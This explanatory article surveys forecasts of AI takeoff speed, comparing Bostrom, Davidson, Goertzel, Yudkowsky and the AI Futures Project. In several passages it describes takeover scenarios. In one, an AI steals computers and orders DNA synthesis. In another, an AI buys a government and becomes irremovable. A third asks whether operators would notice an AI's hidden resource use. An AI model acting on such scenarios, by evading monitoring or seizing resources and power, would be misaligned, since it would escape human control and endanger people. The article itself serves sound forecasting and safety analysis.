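# Technological singularity timelines: a takeoff of about five years, and gradual human-AI integration

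## What "singularity" and "takeoff" mean, and when the clock starts

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change faster than people can predict or control it. In most accounts, the main driver is artificial intelligence (AI), especially AI that helps build its own successors. The transition from one specified level of AI to a specified higher level is usually called takeoff. Writers disagree about whether a takeoff would last days, years or decades, and some doubt that one will happen. Their estimates of its length differ partly because they are timing different things.

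The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The remark is a single sentence in a long memoir and does not mention thinking machines. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The technological sense is looser, requiring only that change outrun human foresight or control, not that any quantity become infinite.

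In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work, including designing machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge connected this idea to the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), applying it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

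Vinge thought that von Neumann had probably meant ordinary progress, which in Vinge's view would bring new riches but no singularity without superhuman intellect. His possible routes to that intellect included computers, large networks together with their users, biological improvement of the brain, and interfaces so intimate that their users would themselves count as superhuman. The idea of people merging with machines has therefore been part of the subject for as long as the idea of machines surpassing people.

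Accounts of takeoff all involve two levels of AI. Strong AI can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as a human professional. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their definitions vary. Philosophers also use "strong AI" for a separate claim, that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

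### A date and a length

When takeoff begins and how long it lasts are separate forecasts, but they are easy to confuse because both get shorter when people become more impressed with AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. That changes a starting date, but by itself it implies nothing about whether getting from automated coding to superintelligence would take six months or twenty years. Someone could expect strong AI next year followed by a long plateau, or nothing until 2070 and then a jump in a single week.

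The arrival date of strong AI and the speed of takeoff may still be connected in practice. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that when strong AI is easy to build, takeoff also tends to be quick. Takeoff is the last part of the total development time, so it can't be long if the total is short. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has the same correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff. Kokotajlo, who helped build that model, is not sure the correlation is right. He points out that if strong AI comes late, an enormous stock of computing hardware will have accumulated, and whatever method finally works could use it at once. The direction of the link is therefore open to dispute, and a report of "shorter timelines" should not count as evidence for a faster takeoff without an argument linking the two.

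Forecasts of either kind also depend on assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. If takeoff took ten years because of a moratorium, that would not refute a forecast of a two-year takeoff made under this assumption.

### Three clocks

A statement such as "takeoff will last five years" has no definite meaning unless its author names the starting and finishing levels. Most of the literature uses one of three choices for these levels.

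The oldest of them comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* shaped the debate for a decade. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his question as how long it would take to get from human-level general machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent machine. Between those two points Bostrom places "crossover", after which the system's own actions drive its improvement more than outsiders' work does. On this picture, the clock starts when AI reaches the human level, before it contributes most of the effort behind its own progress.

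Davidson starts the clock much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops it when AI could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and the mental part of work done on site, so a plumber's assessment of the pipes counts but turning the wrench does not. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, since a single success such as automated driving might account for it, and 50% too high, since AI might already be transforming the world by then. He chose this period because he thinks the larger disagreement about speed concerns the time from AI that is below human level but hugely consequential to AI at human level, which Bostrom's clock leaves out.

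Davidson's model of AI progress gives about five years for this stretch with his best-guess inputs. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the ranges he considered plausible, the median fell to 2.9 years. The stretch lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth. For software and hardware research tasks alone, the median in the same runs was 4.3 years. After adjusting for what the model omits, Davidson's own median estimates were three years for tasks in the economy at large and five for research tasks.

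Davidson's estimate of about five years covers the approach to strong AI and ends roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. For the period Bostrom had in mind, Davidson's best guess was less than a year. Davidson's five years and a Bostrom-style "within months" can therefore both be true.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a clock that overlaps both. It starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all the coding work of a company trying to build AGI. It ends with artificial superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. An Automated Coder need not be strong AI, since it may still be worse than people at choosing which experiments to run and at work outside AI research. Between these two points, AI comes to at least match top human experts at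 virtually everything, which is a stricter standard than matching an ordinary professional.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this whole passage takes under one year and a 60% chance that it takes under three. The model, run with his own settings, had produced 26% and 43%. He adjusted for factors outside the model, chiefly the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, so a good part of the three-year figure rests on judgement. In August 2026 the group revised the model to include the time needed to train new systems before software improvements take effect, and AI Futures Project reports that this makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The group's 2026 updates also reword the starting point, describing the Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers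 than give up AI for coding. This is easier to picture than a share of tasks, but still hard to observe from outside a company.

The same events can give different takeoff lengths, depending on the definition. Suppose AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive work in January 2028, a company fully automates its coding in January 2030, AI that can replace all human cognitive work arrives in January 2033, and superintelligence follows in September 2033. Takeoff lasts five years by Davidson's definition, three years and eight months by the AI Futures Project's, and eight months by Bostrom's.

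### Hard, semi-hard and soft

Writers also sort takeoffs by duration, usually using Bostrom's clock or a similar one. A hard takeoff lasts minutes to months, and a soft takeoff lasts years to decades. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses "semi-hard" for an intermediate takeoff of a few years. "Fast" and "slow" are rough synonyms for hard and soft.

Definitions of takeoff vary by author. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* divides takeoffs into two categories, as do Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, while Bostrom uses three. Cotton-Barratt and Ord start the clock at "near human-level" AI, which may be slightly earlier than Bostrom's starting point.

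| Source | Hard or fast | Moderate | Soft or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence 6*, on Bostrom | minutes to days | months or years | decades or centuries |
| LessWrong Wiki | minutes, days or months | no such category | years or decades |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | days, weeks or months | no such category | years or decades |

Bostrom would call a takeoff moderate whether it took three months or five years. The others would call three months hard or fast. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call five years slow, and Goertzel would consider it close to semi-hard. The labels are therefore a poor substitute for a length in months or years.

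Whether a takeoff lasts months or years still matters in practice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would let safety researchers see what kind of AI they faced and give public concern time to grow, perhaps enough to multiply the total work on safety by hundreds. In a takeoff of days, people would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

The end point of takeoff can also vary. In one definition on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, takeoff ends when AI is both superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. These two conditions may be met at different times. Davidson thinks that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to, and he places that level before superintelligence.

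### What AI can do and what it does to the economy

One could also time a takeoff by economic growth, for instance from the year in which world output grows by 5% to the year in which it grows by 30%. Davidson considered this measure and set it aside. It has the advantage that statisticians can observe growth directly, but AI might become far more capable while output barely rose, because some other part of production had become the bottleneck. For example, AI might design a better drug in an afternoon, but the drug would still have to go through clinical trials.

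His 20% and 100% marks therefore describe what AI could do if organisations chose to use it. By "readily" he means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable, and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the job needs, so a system that can perform a task may still be unable to automate it if only a few hundred copies can run.

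World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it pays for human labour. AI at the starting mark, able to take over 20% of that labour, would therefore add roughly $10 trillion a year if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. By the same reckoning, 1% of cognitive work is worth about $0.5 trillion a year. When Davidson wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive work at the time.

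Other writers allow economic change to define the end of takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord place the end either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work. These endpoints could be many years apart, because the economic one requires robots, factories and permission as well as intelligence.

AI revenue does provide some evidence of capability. The AI Futures Project now uses it as one of three ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. It found that revenue at the leading AI company has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on how much computing power a company uses to run its models and on the margin it earns from them. Booming sales and modest growth figures are therefore both weak evidence about whether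 takeoff is happening, on any of the three clocks.

### Four views

Some writers expect a sharp singularity, in which self-improving AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months. Others expect a takeoff of about five years, fast by historical standards but slow enough for people to notice and respond while it happens. Advocates of a gradual merger expect neural interfaces, which read from or write to the nervous system, to keep people connected to AI as it improves, so that humans take part in the change. Sceptics expect no singularity, because they think technical progress will run into diminishing returns or firm limits long before it exceeds human understanding and control.

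## The case for a sharp singularity within days or months

The idea that machines could leave people behind almost at once goes back to a single paragraph in Good's 1965 paper. With two assumptions that Good left unstated there, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can build a machine that outdoes them at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. Such a machine would therefore be a better designer than the people who built it, so it could design a machine better than itself.
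4. Each new machine could do the same in turn, and the gains would not shrink so quickly that the process stalled.
5. Each round would take little time.

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if premise 4 is true. Suppose the first machine designs a successor ten points better than itself, the successor manages a gain of five points, and the next a gain of two and a half. If the gains keep halving, every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" rules this out by assuming that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Even if that thesis is true, the explosion might last a century, so anyone who expects it to take days or months also needs premise 5.

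The best-known defender of a sharp takeoff is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a nuclear reactor to illustrate the difference between return, which is how much each step produces, and delay, which is how long the step takes. A reaction sustains itself when each neutron leads, on average, to at least one new neutron. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring the average to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

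Yudkowsky uses the uranium example to show that the same return per round can give very different speeds depending on the delay between rounds, not to claim that minds behave like uranium. In AI development, that delay is the generation time, the time from one system to the improved successor it helps build.

### Copies and spare hardware

A human researcher needs decades of upbringing and education, sleeps every night, and passes on knowledge slowly through speech and writing. Copying an AI that does research would immediately produce another with the same skills. Yudkowsky adds that few people are scientists, that most scientists work on other problems, and that they duplicate much of one another's thinking. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to improving AI. He bases this impression on a list of inefficiencies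 and offers no calculation.

An AI might also think faster. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred successive steps. A single processor from 2013 could perform around 10¹⁴ successive steps in a day. A processor step is much simpler than a thought, though, and Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than raw speed. Fast thinkers would also have to wait for experiments, but he argues that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' brains limit them more than their instruments do. He accepts that particle physics and astronomy are exceptions, because their accelerators and telescopes are already in constant demand.

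Existing computers could make the jump larger. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the common argument that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI before 2060. According to Sandberg's summary of their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), if hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so at first the explosion can go no faster than hardware improves.

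If software is the obstacle, computers will keep improving for years after they could have run such an AI. Whoever finds the right program will have far more hardware than it needs, a surplus called a hardware overhang. A project with enough computers to run 10,000 copies would gain 10,000 researchers on the first day. Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would probably be soft and a late one sharp, and that a late but smooth singularity is hard to defend. The same surplus is why Kokotajlo doubts that early arrival and fast takeoff go together.

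A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objects that overhangs are one-off events and that AI has probably used them up already. An overhang could still cause one very large jump, but it could not sustain an intelligence explosion.

### An AI that rewrites its own design

Yudkowsky's central mechanism is an AI improving itself, which doesn't require spare hardware. He uses the term "seed AI" for a program that can understand and redesign the algorithms it thinks with, so each improvement makes it better at finding the next. His 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year will have the same income forever, but that income would grow if the friend bought more bonds with the money. People already reinvest discoveries in better tools, but they have never been able to reinvest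 them in larger or faster brains. An AI could, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

Self-modification alone does not produce rapid growth. A compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, can compile itself and become faster. But the faster compiler produces the same instructions as before, so compiling itself again brings no further gain. Yudkowsky gives this example in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, and he accepts that most AIs would never take off. In his view, a self-improving AI either gets stuck or starts to grow rapidly, because a steady, moderate climb would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

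In *Hard Takeoff*, another of his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky wrote that jumps and bottlenecks make the path of a takeoff impossible to calculate. A reader replied that someone who cannot calculate the path has no grounds for calling a gradual one unlikely. This is a good objection to his reasoning, because uncertainty about the path makes a sharp takeoff possible without making it the default.

In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario of a possible breakthrough, an AI improves its code, rents or steals more computers, and becomes able to predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Yudkowsky allows that the stage before superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years. Predicting protein structures has since proved less decisive than the scenario suggests.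 AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, now predicts the structures of most known proteins, but no molecular factories have followed.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6* gives in words:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or the AI put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's crossover is the point where the AI replaces people as the main source of optimization power.

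Suppose an AI starts with a capability of 1, its developers supply one unit of effort, and recalcitrance stays at 10, so each unit of effort adds 0.1 to capability each month. The table shows how many months the AI would need to reach higher levels, depending on who supplies the effort.

| Optimization power | Months to 2 | Months to 8 | Months to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers only, always 1 | 10 | 70 | 9,990 |
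| Equal to the AI's capability | 6.9 | 20.8 | 69.1 |
| Equal to the square of its capability | 5 | 8.8 | 9.99 |

If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, stays constant and only developers improve the AI, its capability rises linearly. If the optimization power applied to the AI instead grows in step with its capability and equals it, capability doubles about every seven months, and a thousandfold improvement takes almost six years. Growth is then exponential but can still be quite slow.

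A sharp takeoff needs a further condition, such as very low recalcitrance. If recalcitrance were 0.5 instead of 10, the same thousandfold improvement would take three and a half months. Power might also grow faster than capability, for instance if a smarter AI could obtain more hardware and run more copies of itself. In the bottom row, the climb from 8 to 1,000 takes less than six weeks.

We can't use Bostrom's formula to determine which row is realistic, because intelligence has no agreed unit and nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from the progress it is supposed to explain. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, recalcitrance rises, and progress can become very slow even in the bottom row's scenario.

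### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky thinks recalcitrance does not rise steeply near the human level, mainly because there seems to have been no such rise during human evolution. Natural selection took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. If each advance had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Yudkowsky admits that these milestones are arbitrary, so he relies more on brain size, which grew at a steady or slightly rising rate.

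He also draws on the mathematics of natural selection. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a whole population. In a population of *N*, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With 10,000 individuals, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations to do so. One that raises it by 0.01% has a 0.02% chance and takes about 180,000 generations, a large part of the few hundred thousand that separate humans from chimpanzees. If improvements to the brain had become that small, brain evolution would nearly have stopped.

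Energy use supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, more efficient brain designs would have let brains shrink. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection produced this growth without foresight, and better brains did not make the process itself more effective. Yudkowsky expects an AI that redesigns itself to do much better, since each success would make it a better designer.

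However, part of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which lets millions of people pool what they learn. Crossing the threshold to language may have brought an enormous gain that no further improvement in brains could repeat. Yudkowsky considers this possibility at length but finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already passed every important threshold, especially since people cannot copy skills directly from one mind to another or rewrite their own thinking.

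In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another 2008 post, he guesses that one improvement led to the next, for example that modelling other minds helped our ancestors to model their own. The whole case rests on one lineage, but it counts against a barrier just above chimpanzee level and gives some support to premise 4. It doesn't support premise 5, because even a favourable mutation needed thousands of years to spread.

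### One project or a whole economy

In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky defended a fast and local jump, in which one AI would far outstrip everything around it within weeks or hours. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence would be extremely important, but he did not expect one project to get far ahead of everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) later published the exchange as a book.

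Hanson expected something closer to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with a chain of inventions by different people, from gears to the steam engine to the railway, each making the next possible. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, which Hanson had not confirmed, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny share of all progress in computer science, so the first human-level systems would speed up the economy without overtaking it. Hanson still estimated that the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one system could get far ahead of the others.

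Yudkowsky's answer depends on how easily improvements spread. Other countries copy a leading country's inventions, which keeps it from pulling ever further ahead. Chimpanzees could not copy the genes behind human brains, so humans did pull ahead. He thought AI might resemble the human case if there were only a few leading projects, they kept their methods secret, and their programs were too different to exchange parts. A project seven days ahead at the start could then turn its lead into a decisive one. He also argued that estimates based on past economies leave out the most important change, because no firm has ever been able to hire a researcher with a brain three times the normal size. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean treating it as negligible.

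A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, checks the predictions the two made along the way and judges that Hanson probably did a little better. Its author concedes that the predictions are hard to score, and commenters dispute several verdicts, including one on whether AI systems can easily exchange parts. The review says this is fairly easy for neural networks, since developers can adapt one network to new uses or average the weights of closely related ones. Some commenters reply that companies mostly train new systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's picture would suggest.

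His conditions for a local takeoff now only partly hold. A few companies lead the field and keep many of their methods secret, but they build broadly similar systems, and one company can often use another's new ideas.

### Would anyone notice?

Goertzel thinks an intelligence explosion is likely but doubts the most extreme version of a sharp takeoff. In IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, he and Richard Loosemore argue that possible bottlenecks such as investment, experiments and the speed of light are unlikely to prevent one. In his post *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), he considers it unlikely that an AI could go from below human level to far above it in five minutes, because its operators would probably notice it ordering hardware, using the network in unusual ways or showing strange patterns of memory use.

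He also thinks a human-level AI would consider a sudden bid for power too risky and would do better to earn money and recruit human helpers. This is one reason he expects the change to take a few years.

A reader of the post replies that large AI systems often run for months, that researchers go home at night, and that an odd memory pattern might be routine maintenance. The people in charge might also want the takeoff to continue. A defender of a sharp singularity can add that better algorithms could make an AI much more capable on the computers it already has, without any purchase that would reveal what it was doing.

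These replies work better for a takeoff of weeks than for one of five minutes. Goertzel's point about monitoring counts against a jump that nobody sees coming, but people can watch a process for weeks and still fail to stop it. His argument about the AI's caution is about seizing power, and an AI could become far more intelligent without trying to do that.

### What large trained models change

Good and Yudkowsky wrote before today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks that companies train on vast amounts of data in large data centers. Premise 1 now looks stronger, because these systems became broadly capable through fairly simple training methods applied on a growing scale, without anyone first having to work out how human thought works.

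The inference in premise 3 is now somewhat weaker, because AI models have to be trained. Good treated designing a better machine as intellectual work, but an AI with a good idea for its successor must still test the idea in experiments and then train the new model. A trained model also does not closely resemble a seed AI, because its abilities lie in billions of numerical weights that neither it nor its developers can read and revise like ordinary program code. It can improve the code that trains the next model, but it then has to wait for that model to be trained.

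The evidence on premise 4 is mixed. Yudkowsky argued from evolution that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily require exponentially more computing power. Yet companies have reached the present level by greatly increasing the computing power behind their models. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* attributes about half the progress to computing power, even using the estimates most favorable to Yudkowsky. Another replies that algorithms have been improving faster than computing power has grown.

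Hardware overhang now comes from the gap between the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it. Leading companies already train on roughly as much hardware as they can obtain, which is Sandberg's condition for a soft start. But training a model takes far more computation than running one copy, so a data center that has just finished a training run can immediately run a great many copies. Software that cut the computation each copy needs to a tenth would then allow ten times as many on the same chips. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that an AI already using vast amounts of hardware might be hard to speed up, but added that better algorithms would bring larger gains on such a system.

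Premise 5 has lost the most support. If each new generation needs a two-month training run, only one run fits into a three-month takeoff and none into a one-week takeoff. Either that one run would have to produce an enormous gain, or most of the improvement would have to come from short additional training, better tools or more efficient ways of running existing models. These methods already improve AI systems, but nobody has shown that they could take one from human level to far beyond it. A takeoff within several months is therefore much easier to defend than one within days.

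## The case for a takeoff of about five years

If each new generation of AI takes months to build, a takeoff that needs several generations could easily last years, but this is not a reason to expect five in particular. Only some of the writers who give figures in this range calculated them.

### People and institutions

In Goertzel's *Semihard Takeoff*, AI goes from slightly below human intelligence to far above it in a few years, with people, companies and governments involved throughout. Goertzel thought they would take part willingly, because once early systems could do valuable work, organizations would push hard to use them for profit and prestige. The AI would then gain money and influence with almost no effort.

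His example is an AI that makes a fortune trading futures and buys the support of Azerbaijan's leaders. The country grows rich, pays people to work for the AI and perhaps acquires nuclear weapons, while the AI continues to improve itself. Other governments would hesitate to attack a peaceful country for being clever and prosperous, and by the time the AI is far beyond human level, nobody can remove it.

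Goertzel's post mentions five years only in an illustration, not as a calculated figure. In it, an AI takes five years to get from a toddler's level to an adult's and five more to become superhuman. He says even this would be sudden on the scale of human history. Ten years later, Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* (2024) reported a similar estimate from him. He expected radically superhuman AI "within a few years" of human-level AI, unless the AI holds back its own development out of caution.

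Institutional involvement does not by itself make a takeoff slow. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains why the AI in a scenario he co-wrote stays inside the company that built it, even though its goals conflict with the company's. The leading companies control most of the computing power, so an AI that escaped would probably fall behind those that stayed. Inside the company, the AI could be making nearly all the strategic decisions within months because it makes them so much better than people do. The scenario has as much human involvement as Goertzel's, yet its takeoff lasts less than a year. Goertzel gives good reasons to expect people to take part, but the five-year estimate needs a separate argument.

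### Ten thousand times more effective compute

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy calculates the length of takeoff from the resources that go into AI development. It measures progress by effective compute, the computation used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute.

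Davidson assumed that a very large amount of computation would have been enough to train strong AI even with the methods of 2020, and that better algorithms reduce that amount. His best guess was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, and 10³² for AI that can perform 20% of them. Takeoff, as he defines it, therefore lasts about as long as it takes developers to increase the effective compute of their largest training run 10,000-fold.

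Nobody can measure this gap in advance, and Davidson thought that anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was possible. OpenAI's training run for GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as its run for GPT-2, and Davidson guessed from this that two more increases of that size, a factor of 90,000 in total, might close the gap.

Evidence from brain size suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. At that rate, a brain ten times as large would add 120 points, which Davidson thought might be enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training computation. Davidson admitted that this was a heroic extrapolation. It also doesn't account for how uneven AI can be, since a system that is excellent at a few tasks can start doing useful work long before it can do everything. His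 figure of 10,000 is a compromise between estimates like these.

Davidson then estimated how fast effective compute would grow as algorithms improved, chips delivered more computation per dollar, and companies spent more. He assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential when it could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Developers would then triple the share of the world's AI chips in their largest training run every year, and effective compute would grow about fivefold a year. Once that share reached its limit, growth would slow to about two and a half times a year. At these rates, a 10,000-fold increase would take around eight years.

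That figure assumes that nobody uses AI to speed up research. To include AI's help, Davidson adapted a model of automation from growth economics. If AI takes over half of research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labor and total output at least doubles. Output could rise further because AI workers would be plentiful, but the tasks left to people would increasingly limit the gain. With Davidson's guess about the strength of this bottleneck, output could rise at most eightfold. If AI took over 75% of tasks, output would rise between fourfold and about sixtyfold. These gains are immediate, and progress would slow again as researchers used up the easier discoveries.

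The table shows how the estimate changed as Davidson made the calculation more complete.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without AI help | 8 |
| Full model without AI help | 12 |
| Full model with AI help | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2.9 |

The full model adds bottlenecks that are missing from the simple one, and these lengthen takeoff by four years. Help from AI then shortens it by a factor of about two and a half. The median of the varied runs is lower still, partly because Davidson rejected inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which left a typical gap of about 2,000 instead of 10,000. In many runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development when takeoff began.

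Davidson also argues against a takeoff of several decades. If AI that falls short of the human level can still add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy, investors will spend heavily on larger training runs, and the AI will speed up research. Developers will then reach strong AI within about ten years, unless it needs an enormous amount of computation. Anyone who expects the gap to last decades has to believe either that the weaker AI will not be worth much or that strong AI is extremely hard to train.

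Both computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model originally predicted strong AI in 2040, but with updated inputs it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. The update probably shortens takeoff as well. When Davidson reran his model with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

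### The arithmetic with faster growth

One can do a simpler version of this calculation by hand. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the number of years is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of that factor. Suppose that each year the computation in the largest training run grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase takes log₁₀(10,000)/log₁₀(15) = 4/1.18, or 3.4 years.

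Computation may not keep growing at that rate, because developers need money, electricity and chip factories. If it only doubles each year while algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the same increase takes 5.1 years. The table gives the times for other gaps within Davidson's range, and for the slower growth he expected once developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips.

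| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a 10-fold gap | Years for a 10,000-fold gap | Years for a 100-million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 10.1 | 20.1 |

None of these figures includes any speedup from AI. Suppose that AI doubles the average pace of algorithmic research during takeoff, so that algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. The 10,000-fold increase then takes 2.4 years if computation grows fivefold a year, and 3.2 years if it doubles. AI shortens the takeoff by one year in the fast case and almost two in the slow one, where algorithms account for more of the progress. The estimate of almost two years may be too high, though, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

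Companies would also need time to collect training data, fit AI into their research and move people out of jobs that AI has taken over. Davidson allowed for such delays by making his takeoffs about 30% longer. The same adjustment would turn 3.2 years into 4.1, and 5.1 years into 6.7. Five years is therefore a reasonable estimate for this stretch if growth in computing power slows and AI gives only moderate help with research, but it is too long if growth continues at its fastest rate and AI helps a lot.

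### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from a later starting point than Davidson does, and continues to superintelligence. In *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the group's scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated a median of about one year. Their starting point is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but 30 times faster. The company developing it must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human researchers on 5% of its computing power.

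For each step from there to superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no increase in training computation. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the step, and ran a simulation in which the speedup rose gradually between those two values. The table gives the median times.

| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up from AI | Simulated time |
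|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

AI would fit more than a century of human research into about a year. This estimate depends on the speed-ups, most of which are guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research overall only five times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Most of the gain would come from using chips better, for example by running smaller experiments, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping failed runs early.

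They added up the separate gains for the superhuman AI researcher and got a speed-up of 417 times, which they rejected because it felt too high. They settled on 25 times after consulting small surveys, including one that polled eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The estimate of 19 years depends heavily on a single guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would take 10 years of human research to automate the work of a typical AI researcher and five more to match the best, which raises the total by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. They defined the next step, from the best human researcher to a superintelligent one, as twice as large, so the total has to rise by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to 33.75, which takes about 19 years. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of five, the factor would be 2, and the next step would take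 60 years. Their 80% interval for that step reflects this sensitivity, ranging from a few days to more than a century.

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with a model that has a slower median takeoff. The new model puts more emphasis on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The project looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures, and concluded that research taste would probably improve more slowly than the old forecast implied. The new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. It also allows computing power to grow during takeoff, which makes very slow takeoffs less likely.

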